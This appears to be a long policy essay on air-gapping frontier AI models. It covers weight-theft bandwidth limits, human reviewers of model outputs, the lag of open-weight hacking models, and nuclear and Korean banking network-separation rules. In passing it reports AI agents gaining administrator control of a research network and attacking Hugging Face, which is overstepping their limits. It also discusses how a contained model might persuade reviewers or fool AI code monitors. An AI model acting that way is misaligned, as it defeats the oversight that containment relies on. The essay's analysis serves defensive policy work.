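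A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could compress them by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, if they did some retraining afterwards. The lower figure comes from an experiment on a model with only 1.5 billion weights. The higher one is more speculative, though the results suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. Both ratios assume an original size of two bytes per weight, or two terabytes for a trillion-weight model.

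| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | About 250 years |
| Weights compressed 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | About 32 years |
| Weights compressed 100 times | 20 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | About 5 years |
| A 30-kilobyte document | 30 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 4 minutes |

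A slow theft also gives the defender more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the chance that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If the daily chance of detection is one in a thousand, a thief who needs five years has about a 16% chance of finishing undetected, and one who needs 32 years has about one chance in 100,000. Someone who needs four minutes to send a document would almost certainly succeed.

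A limit on outgoing data can work even if it isn't perfect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that tolerating a small leak makes the necessary defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, copying out even a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes preliminary limits of this kind on the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the company's weights. The SL5 standard calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody detects the theft. The standard does not set a number, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and on how much data the facility has to send out.

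The second of these is the main difficulty. At about three kilobytes a page, a link of one kilobit per second can carry 3,600 pages a day. If an average user of a text service generates ten pages a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the link could serve 360 people, which might be plenty for a research group or a small agency. A service with a million such users would have to send out 30 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the uncompressed terabyte of weights could get out in about a month, and the smallest compressed version in 16 hours. A thief would have to replace every real answer to go that fast, and users would notice. But even a small share of the traffic might be enough to get the compressed weights out within months.

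Operators can tighten the limit by making the answers smaller. The SL5 standard suggests removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out combined results instead of raw ones. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly and then compressed the text to about 3% of its original size. At that ratio, the million users would need 0.9 gigabytes a day, and the uncompressed terabyte would take about three years to leave. Users would have to accept shorter answers and run their own model to decompress them.

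A limit on a network link also does not stop people from carrying data out on a drive. If a facility holds its link to a kilobit per second but lets engineers leave with unchecked disks, data can leave faster on the disks than over the link. The limit has to cover everything that leaves, including backups, log files and faulty equipment.

A limit on volume can't stop a short dangerous answer without making the link useless, so somebody has to read the answers. If the link were slow enough that a 30-kilobyte document took a year to cross, it would carry about one character every 20 minutes.

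### The people who read the answers

A person who needs two minutes per page can read 240 pages in an eight-hour day, so a facility that filled its one-kilobit link would need 15 full-time reviewers to read everything, or 30 if two people had to read each page. In practice the number of reviewers would limit how much could cross the gap, and the link would be idle much of the time.

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when nearly everything they read is harmless. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and a reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 answers, she would stop about 100 harmless ones and probably the dangerous one. Because more than 99% of her alarms would be false, her colleagues would soon get used to overruling her.

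A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses a tenth of the dangerous answers, together they miss one in a hundred, but if both miss the same well-disguised tenth, the second reviewer adds nothing. It is better to pair people with different training, such as a biologist and a security specialist, and to keep each from seeing the other's decision until both have decided. An operator can measure how often reviewers miss dangerous answers by slipping known ones into the queue.

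Some reviewers might leak an answer deliberately. Model weights are too large to memorise, as IAPS points out, but a method for making a toxin may not be. A two-person rule cannot stop a reviewer from remembering what she read. The operator can reduce the damage by limiting how many people see complete answers on a dangerous subject, but it still has to trust the people who see them.

Companies are poorly placed to vet their own employees. Under the SL5 standard, employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The company also interviews those with the most sensitive access, and it repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. But it can use only the records that private employers may lawfully obtain, and the standard says companies may need the government's help to vet people well enough. The standard also lists as an open question whether companies can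 monitor employees closely in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

The model could also talk an honest, competent reviewer into something. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on AI persuasion, from four experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations. In each conversation, an AI model or a person tried to change a participant's mind. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

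AI was more persuasive than every human group tested. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive after they were coached with a tool built around it. In a test with real money, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

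AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at telling when their partner had made things up.

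These conversations were quite unlike a reviewer's work. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and nobody told them whether it was a person or a machine. They were discussing British policy or a £1 donation, and had almost nothing to lose by changing their minds. A reviewer would know that she was dealing with a model that might be dangerous, and she would have training, written rules, a colleague and a job to lose. A 13-point shift in someone's opinion of a policy is therefore weak evidence of how often a trained employee would release a file she was required to hold.

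Other differences make the reviewer's position worse. The typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, while a reviewer might read the same model's work every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. They also told the models to persuade by giving information, whereas a model trying to sway a reviewer might use flattery, threats or appeals for sympathy. The effects mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but even a temporary effect could lead a reviewer to approve a release that nobody can undo.

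The experiments suggest some precautions. The reviewer should not be able to converse with the model. If she needs something explained, she can ask a human specialist. She should also not be the person who asked the question, since that person wants the answer. The model's output should contain the answer without any argument for releasing it. Short answers should help too, though even the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down was about as persuasive as the average coached debater.

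### When reviewers cannot judge the content

Human review works best when the reviewer knows enough to check the answer. Operators will often want a model for problems that their staff cannot solve, so reviewers will struggle to assess many of its most valuable answers. A reviewer without the right training might see nothing wrong in a list of changes to a virus's genes, and more time would not help her much.

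Hiring specialists solves part of this. A virologist can recognise many dangerous results that a general reviewer would miss, but she then becomes one of the few people who know them, so the operator has to vet her especially carefully. If the model's work goes beyond what any specialist understands, the reviewer has to choose between approving something she can't follow and rejecting something that may be harmless and useful, and managers who want results will push her to approve it.

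Reviewers can sometimes check an answer without understanding how the model reached it. A proof-checking program can confirm a mathematical proof that no one on the staff could follow. Engineers can run code on an isolated machine to see whether it does its job, although this won't rule out a hidden function that activates later. For some biological answers, the only conclusive test would be to make the dangerous thing.

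Automatic monitors can at least handle the volume. NIST's July 2026 draft guidance for AI data centres lists monitoring input and output tokens as a control, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). An operator could have a second model read every answer and send the doubtful ones to a person. But the second model may have the same blind spots as the first, especially if one company trained both. The SL5 standard also warns of inputs designed to fool AI systems that review code, and a capable model might produce outputs that do the same.

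An operator could also restrict answers to a number, a choice from a fixed list, or yes or no, which leaves little room for hidden material or persuasion. Rinberg and colleagues tested how much such small answers can help. Anthropic's small Haiku model attempted problems in maths, science and coding, then asked the larger Opus model ten yes-or-no questions and revised its work. Depending on the test, this corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers to problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model could solve.

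Haiku did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own ten questions, so most of that improvement did not come from Opus. On one set of school maths problems, Haiku corrected 19% of its failures alone and 23% with Opus's help. A few yes-or-no answers therefore seem to pass on only a little of a stronger model's ability, which helps containment but makes the model less useful. The reviewer would still have to look at each user's questions as a series, because someone who already knew most of a dangerous method might need only a few confirmations.

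If the staff cannot check an answer, the operator should keep it inside the facility and record how often this happens. A facility that holds back most of its answers is spending a great deal of money on work nobody can use, and its operator would do better to give the model problems whose answers people can check.

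## Dealing with copies outside the gap

An air gap confines only the copies of a model behind it. It can stop those copies from attacking outside systems, but it does much less to stop people who want a model's abilities for themselves, because they may be able to get a comparable model elsewhere. They could download published weights or steal unpublished ones. A rival developer could also train a model on the original's answers or build an equally capable one independently.

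### Four ways a capability spreads

An air gap has no effect on weights that their developer has already published, because anyone can download and run them without asking. The French company Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It had opened a preview through its own online service on 6 October, so for about three weeks it could still have withdrawn the model. Mistral promotes the model for defence against cyberattacks but admits that it could make real attacks easier. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* quotes Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, as saying that once a model is out "it's impossible to contain access".

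An air gap helps most against theft, since it blocks remote thieves and delays insiders. But an air gap around the developer's own machines can't protect copies that outsiders already have, and the clearest public cases of models getting out are leaks of such copies. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024, Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

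The closest recent evidence concerns access rather than theft. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control on its research network, and an intruder with the same control would be well placed to look for weights. States that steal weights have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never notice, so the scarcity of public cases is weak evidence that theft is rare.

Distillation needs a large number of the original model's answers. An air gap blocks it if nobody outside can query the model, and a slow, reviewed link to a few vetted users would leave a rival very little to train on. But if a developer trains a model offline and then sells access to it, a rival can collect answers by opening accounts. OpenAI's move to offline training therefore does nothing to prevent distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax,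 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Distillation may spread some abilities better than others. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This would make sense if American companies' classifiers block the most dangerous cyber answers, because a rival cannot train on answers it never receives. Kimi K3 still beat the previous best open-weight model, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping the testers develop attacks.

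An air gap around one developer's model does not stop another developer from building a similar model independently, though it does deny them some answers to copy. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. An American developer would not have prevented any of this by air-gapping its own best model.

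### How far behind open-weight models are

How much isolation helps against these routes depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had lagged the leading model by an average of four months since January. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in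 at least 5% of the recalculations.

This is a generous standard. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to score worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals, so private tests could exaggerate the gap.

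These scores cover general ability, and a model can be strong at mathematics without being much use for breaking into computer networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking ability directly. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

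AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. In one, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when it was new. AISI's overall figure of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 much better than V4-Pro.

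The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. AISI treats these longer tests as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

A newer figure, published on 16 October, is slightly less alarming. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

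| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for V4-Pro |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model when it came out. Headlines have sometimes suggested that hardly any lag is left. SecureWorld's *Alert* announced that GLM-5.2 had matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding bugs, but finding a bug is only one part of an attack.

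### The time that isolation buys

Suppose a developer has a model with a new hacking ability and would normally release it on 1 January 2027. People could then start trying to get past its safeguards and misuse it that day. If the developer instead kept the model behind an air gap and AISI's range held, an open-weight model with similar ability would appear between about 1 May and 1 August, so the air gap would have delayed attempts at misuse by four to seven months. Epoch AI's October figure would put the open-weight model's arrival in July or the first days of August.

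Defenders could have longer than that if the developer warned them early. If the developer finished the model two months before the planned release and told software companies immediately, they would have six to nine months to prepare.

The estimate assumes that no other closed developer releases a comparable model in the meantime. AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen in two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If one company had isolated its model while the other sold access as usual, the air gap would have delayed access to such abilities by a few weeks at most. The other company's safeguards would still have made misuse harder than it is with a downloaded model. But a developer acting alone gives up its sales for less benefit than the lag figures suggest, which is a good reason for a rule that binds all developers.

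The lag could also change. If developers stopped selling access to their most capable models, rivals would have fewer answers to distil and might take longer to catch up, though nobody has measured how much longer. But a developer could shorten the lag by publishing a breakthrough straight away. AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps on the same schedule.

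### What it takes to run a copy

The people who could use a published model also need hardware, and the memory it requires is easy to estimate. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 2,100 gigabytes. Engineers can compress each weight to half a byte, usually with a small loss of ability, which brings the total down to

1.05 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 525 gigabytes

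Nvidia's DGX Station, a workstation that fits beside a desk, has 748 gigabytes of memory. The compressed model would fit in that memory and leave more than 200 gigabytes for the documents or code it is processing.

It would also run at a tolerable speed. Mistral Large 4 is divided into specialised parts, and only about 52 billion weights are active at each step, according to news.at. The machine has to read about 26 gigabytes of weights to produce each token. Even if all the weights were in the workstation's slower memory, at 400 gigabytes a second, the model could write about 15 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

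One workstation would be useless for serving thousands of customers and slow for a long attack, in which an agent may work through tens of millions of tokens. Mistral's own examples use a server with eight AI chips. An attacker who doesn't own such a server can rent one, though the hosting company might notice what they are doing. The models are also cheap to use. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token simulated attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models.

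The strongest open-weight hacking model needs much less memory than Mistral's. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, so at half a byte each it takes 160 gigabytes, which fits in some expensive desktop computers. An ordinary gaming PC still has too little memory, but that may soon change. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the general performance of frontier models within a year.

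### Why nobody can recall published weights

If Mistral took Mistral Large 4 off its download page, every copy already downloaded would keep working, and anyone who had one could pass it on by drive or through any file-sharing site. Mistral's licence requires anyone who sells the model as a service to get separate permission. A lawful business will probably comply, but a criminal gang won't. GLM-5.3's MIT licence is much looser and has no such requirement.

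Safeguards also hold up poorly on copies outside the gap. Mistral claims that its model refused 96.6% of harmful requests in tests, the highest rate among open models. But *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that the barriers in Mistral's online service do not automatically carry over to a copy on somebody else's machine, so users have to build their own. A user with bad intentions will leave them out. Developers can train refusals into the weights, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse this easily. AISI did not have to do that with V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task and then did it when asked again. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's limits, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

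The developer can't see the questions people ask a downloaded copy or the answers it gives, so it can't watch for misuse or ban users as it could on its own service. Regulators can't see them either. They may hear about an attack from the victim, who seldom knows whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. The policy argument over open-weight models is also hard to settle because nobody can count how often people misuse them.

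Attackers can use an air gap themselves. Someone looking for flaws in a popular program can load its code and an open-weight model onto a disconnected workstation, work there for weeks, and copy only the finished attack code to a USB drive. Launching the attack requires a connection, but outsiders can't observe the model's use before then.

### What defenders can do with a delay

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute about restricting Anthropic's most capable models irrelevant. Days earlier, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) and told organisations to get ready.

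Uren is right that defenders should plan for attackers who have these abilities. But "moot" is too strong while the best open-weight models remain months behind, because defenders can do a lot in those months. SecureWorld reported that by late May, selected partners with early access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and 271 in an early version of the Firefox browser. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also describes a spike in published vulnerabilities after Mythos appeared.

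Those partners had restricted access to the model, but it was not air-gapped. They would probably have found fewer flaws if they'd had to carry their code into a sealed facility. The delay is most useful if defenders can work with the isolated model while attackers can't, so the operator should set aside space, staff and reviewers for the defenders from the start.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, and the victim only had to click once. An open-weight model can therefore attack a flaw it could not have found itself, once somebody else has published the fix.

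The value of four to seven months depends heavily on who is using the time to prepare. A browser maker can fix its code and update most users well within that period. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve a change, then find a day when it can switch the scanner off. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, said that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Disconnecting the equipment, as Vaughan proposes, would help such slow organisations more than a short delay in the spread of attack tools.

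### Limits on publication

Another reply is that developers may never publish their most dangerous models. Some have become more cautious or more commercial. Epoch AI's data list Meta's Llama 2 models as open-weight, but Meta's 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max. But Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, and Mistral published a model that it says could help attackers. A safety plan shouldn't depend on every developer choosing to keep its most dangerous models private.

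Governments or companies could therefore combine isolation with limits on publication. The October open letter may imply this, since nobody can air-gap a file that anyone can download. The signatories did not say so explicitly, and policy has so far gone the other way. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models does not cover open models.

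A limit could be a waiting period instead of a ban. A developer would test each model behind an air gap before publishing it. If the model's hacking ability exceeded a set threshold, vetted defenders would get it first, and the developer would keep the weights private until the defenders had repaired the worst flaws the model found. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so Z.ai's two weeks were short. If open-weight developers waited an extra three months, the lag of four to seven months would become seven to ten.

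This would work only if the Chinese developers took part, because they publish most of the leading open-weight models. A rule that applied only in Europe and the United States would have delayed Mistral Large 4 but left GLM-5.3 free for anyone to download, so attackers would have lost very little. Z.ai did accept the principle of a delay, though no foreign government forced it to, which gives negotiators a starting point.

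Developers could also try to leave the dangerous ability out of the weights. This is more promising for biology than for hacking, because repairing software and attacking it take mostly the same skills. AISI thinks that measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access could together reduce the risk meaningfully, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

### The case for open models

Open-weight models have advantages, including some for security. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His argument is stronger where defenders are slow to act. But a security team can use its own copy of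 a model during an attack without applying for access or sending its logs to another company.

Users of a downloaded model also can't lose it overnight. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and the company complied within hours, according to SecureWorld. A hospital or foreign ministry that had built its work around either model would have lost access that day. Stock, who works for a company that publishes open weights, told CNA that he was not comfortable with a world without them. Despite his commercial interest, the June order gives his customers good reason to agree.

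Price matters too, especially for small defenders. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI also uses open weights in its safety research, because some studies require looking inside the model. If developers stopped publishing weights, outside researchers would have to rely on older models or on whatever access the companies chose to give them.

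Limits on publishing model weights would also make air-gapping harder for organisations that want it for privacy. A clinic that wants to keep patient records off outside networks can download an open-weight model and run it on a disconnected machine. Without open weights, the clinic would have to persuade a developer to install a closed model on the clinic's premises, and developers mostly offer that to governments and large companies.

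These drawbacks depend on how many models the limit covers. The clinic needs a model that summarises records, and a threshold based on hacking ability would leave it plenty to choose from. The limit would mainly affect security teams that want to run the newest hacking model on their own machines, and a scheme that gave vetted defenders early access could serve many of them. The scheme would have to admit small and foreign firms as well as large American companies, because those left out would have to wait until the model was released for download, when attackers could get it too.

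## How nuclear, banking and state-secrets rules require disconnection

Governments already require some organisations to keep certain computers off outside networks, and lawmakers who wanted to disconnect dangerous AI models could learn from these rules. They apply to American nuclear plants, South Korean financial firms, Chinese offices that handle state secrets and the Singaporean civil service. South Korea's financial regulator now plans to phase out its rule so that banks can use AI to defend themselves.

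### American nuclear plants

*Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (10 CFR 73.54), a US federal regulation, required companies licensed to run nuclear power plants to send a cyber security plan to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by 23 November 2009. They must protect the computers and networks used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. They must provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against attacks up to the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers a plant must be ready for.

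The section never mentions an air gap. It sets the required result and lets each operator propose a method that suits its site. It could not have required an air gap for every protected system, because those systems include emergency communications with people outside the plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 gives operators a ready-made method, though they may use another if it satisfies the rule. The guide dates from 2010, and the commission announced a revised edition in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). The guide sorts a plant's computers into layers. Data may flow out of the most protected layers, for example so that engineers in the office can read a temperature, but no message may travel back in. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, writes in *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* that critical safety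 and security systems have no direct or indirect access to the internet, and that operators isolate them with air gaps or hardware.

Each operator has to work out which of its computers the rule covers, which has caused arguments. In June 2014 the institute asked the NRC to narrow the list because it thought the rule diverted resources from equipment important to radiological safety and security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) refused seven years later. Operators licensed under Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, can choose a softer standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires "reasonable assurance" and lets them scale their protection to the harm an attack could do.

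The NRC approves each operator's plan, and its inspectors periodically check the detailed procedures. Operators must report cyberattacks, assess every change to a protected computer before making it, and keep the supporting records until the NRC terminates the licence. Civil penalties can exceed $300,000 per violation per day. The NRC can also suspend a licence, which is a much bigger threat because the operator loses income whenever its plant is shut.

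Only a few known incidents indicate whether this works. In 2003, before the rule existed, the Slammer worm entered the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, although the reactor was already shut down. In 2017, after the rule took effect, hackers got into the business network of the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. US prosecutors, who later charged three Russian intelligence officers, said the compromised computers were not directly connected to the control equipment. That is how separation should work, but the hackers may not have tried to go further.

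### South Korea's network separation rule

On 20 March 2013 a cyberattack paralysed several South Korean banks and broadcasters. Park, Jeong and Lee (2016) report in *금융권 망분리 현황과 망분리 정책 개선에 대한 고찰* that malware disguised as a software patch reached the financial firms' office computers through the firms' own patch management systems and deleted the data on them. Regulators responded with security measures that included network separation, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2024).

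*Rationalization of Network Segregation for Continuity of Financial Services Following COVID-19* (Choi and Kwak, 2021) translates the central provision, Article 15 of the country's electronic finance regulation. Firms must block their internal business systems from outside networks, including wireless ones. The separation must be physical for servers in the IT room and for the terminals that staff use to operate, develop or secure them. In an office, physical separation means giving an employee two computers, one for internal work and one for the internet. Logical separation uses software to keep the two networks apart on a single computer.

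The rule therefore requires a specific method, unlike the American one. But it does not require a bank to air-gap all of its systems, because customers still have to reach their accounts online.

South Korea's network separation rule covers firms ranging from commercial banks to community credit cooperatives. The Financial Services Commission enforces it, and the Financial Supervisory Service monitors compliance, according to Access Partnership's *The Network Separation Rule in South Korea* (2024). Fines have been small. The payments company Kakao Pay was fined 69.6 million won, or roughly $60,000, in 2021, according to Sung's *FSS Imposes Fine on KakaoPay for 'Network Separation Obligation Violation'*. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) notes that regulators have since started fining firms for each requirement they break instead of each section of the regulation, which could raise the total.

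### What separation cost the banks

Firms had to buy and maintain duplicate equipment, and often commissioned their own software because products that rely on the internet would not work. Staff who were used to cloud services could hardly use basic tools for messaging, video meetings or shared documents, according to ZDNet Korea's *금융권 AI 도입 막던 망분리 규제 완화…SaaS업계 '화색'*. Developers at financial technology companies needed approval each time they moved source code in or out, Asia Economy reported.

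Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for these costs. Access Partnership points out that South Korea spent 0.29% of GDP on cloud services in 2023, compared with 0.8% in Singapore. But those figures cover the whole economy, and banks also faced other obstacles, such as having to inspect a cloud provider's premises before each new use. The Asia Cloud Computing Association, whose industry would profit from abolishing the rule, holds the copyright to the report. Its account of the inconvenience is still credible, because the Financial Services Commission concedes much the same in *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024).

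Choi and Kwak describe financial firms that broke the rule by installing remote-access programs on office computers so that employees could log in from home. During the pandemic, the regulator made an emergency exception for remote work, but the exception required stronger controls. The most secure option was a virtual desktop, which sends an employee a picture of an office computer's screen and keeps the files inside the firm. It was expensive, so mainly large firms used it. Smaller firms were presumably the most tempted to install a cheap remote-access program and risk being caught.

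### Thirteen years of exceptions

The regulator had added exceptions by 2016, after firms complained that parts of the rule did not fit their work. From September 2023 it let selected firms use cloud software through its "regulatory sandbox", a scheme for temporary exemptions. By January 2026, 32 firms had used the scheme to run 85 programs, according to the Financial Services Commission.

Generative AI increased the pressure, because most such services run over the internet. The commission's 2024 roadmap allowed them into the sandbox if firms prepared extra security measures. In the long run, the roadmap would have firms assess their own risks, choose their own controls, and face heavy penalties if those controls failed. This would bring South Korea's rule closer to the American nuclear rule, which specifies the required result.

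Cloud software got a permanent exemption on 20 April 2026, which the regulator announced in *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026). It covers administrative and back-office work but excludes customers' identification and credit data. The Financial Security Institute must screen each program in advance, and firms must evaluate their own compliance every six months. Core banking systems remained separated.

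Until then, the case for loosening the rule had mostly been about efficiency and competitiveness. After Anthropic's Mythos showed how good AI had become at finding software flaws, the Financial Services Commission began to argue that separation was making banks less secure. Its *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026), published in May, offered one-year exemptions to firms that wanted to use outside AI for cyber defence. The 49 firms with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 regular staff could apply, and the regulator chose about ten for the first round.

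The exemption is a no-action letter, in which an authority promises not to punish something that would otherwise break a rule. The Financial Supervisory Service's 2026 letter suspends the clause on physical separation. It lets the chosen firms connect servers in the IT room directly to outside services (its examples include GPT, Claude and Gemini) if they use the services only for security and put substitute controls in place. The AI therefore reaches the part of the bank that the original rule protected most strictly. In return, the firms must report what they learn about AI-enabled attacks, and the government uses the reports to write guidance for the rest of the industry.

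Firms could probably have got some of the benefit without an exemption by running an open-weight model on their own separated machines. Such a model would have been some months behind the best closed ones, and a small lender might not have had the hardware or staff to run it.

By July the commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, wanted to lift the rule completely for the most capable firms and promised plans to do so, according to The Korea Herald's *FSC chief vows swift plan to ease network separation rules*. He said "closing networks" and restricting access could no longer keep pace with AI attacks. In September, the commission lowered the size requirements for the one-year exemptions, according to *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026). This made 75 firms eligible for a second round, from which it intended to choose 15.

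### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 30 September Shinhan Bank discovered that intruders had got past the identity check on a service for loan agents and taken data on nearly 25,700 customers. The regulator passed the intruders' internet addresses to other firms, and six of those firms found intrusions too, according to iXBT.com's *Южная Корея приостановила смягчение банковской киберзащиты после атак с ИИ* (2026). The attacks used ARTEX, a freely available program that automates the search for weaknesses with a language model. A person directed it, mostly at systems for staff and contractors, which were less well protected than the services for customers. The regulator then postponed the second round, one day before the planned selection.

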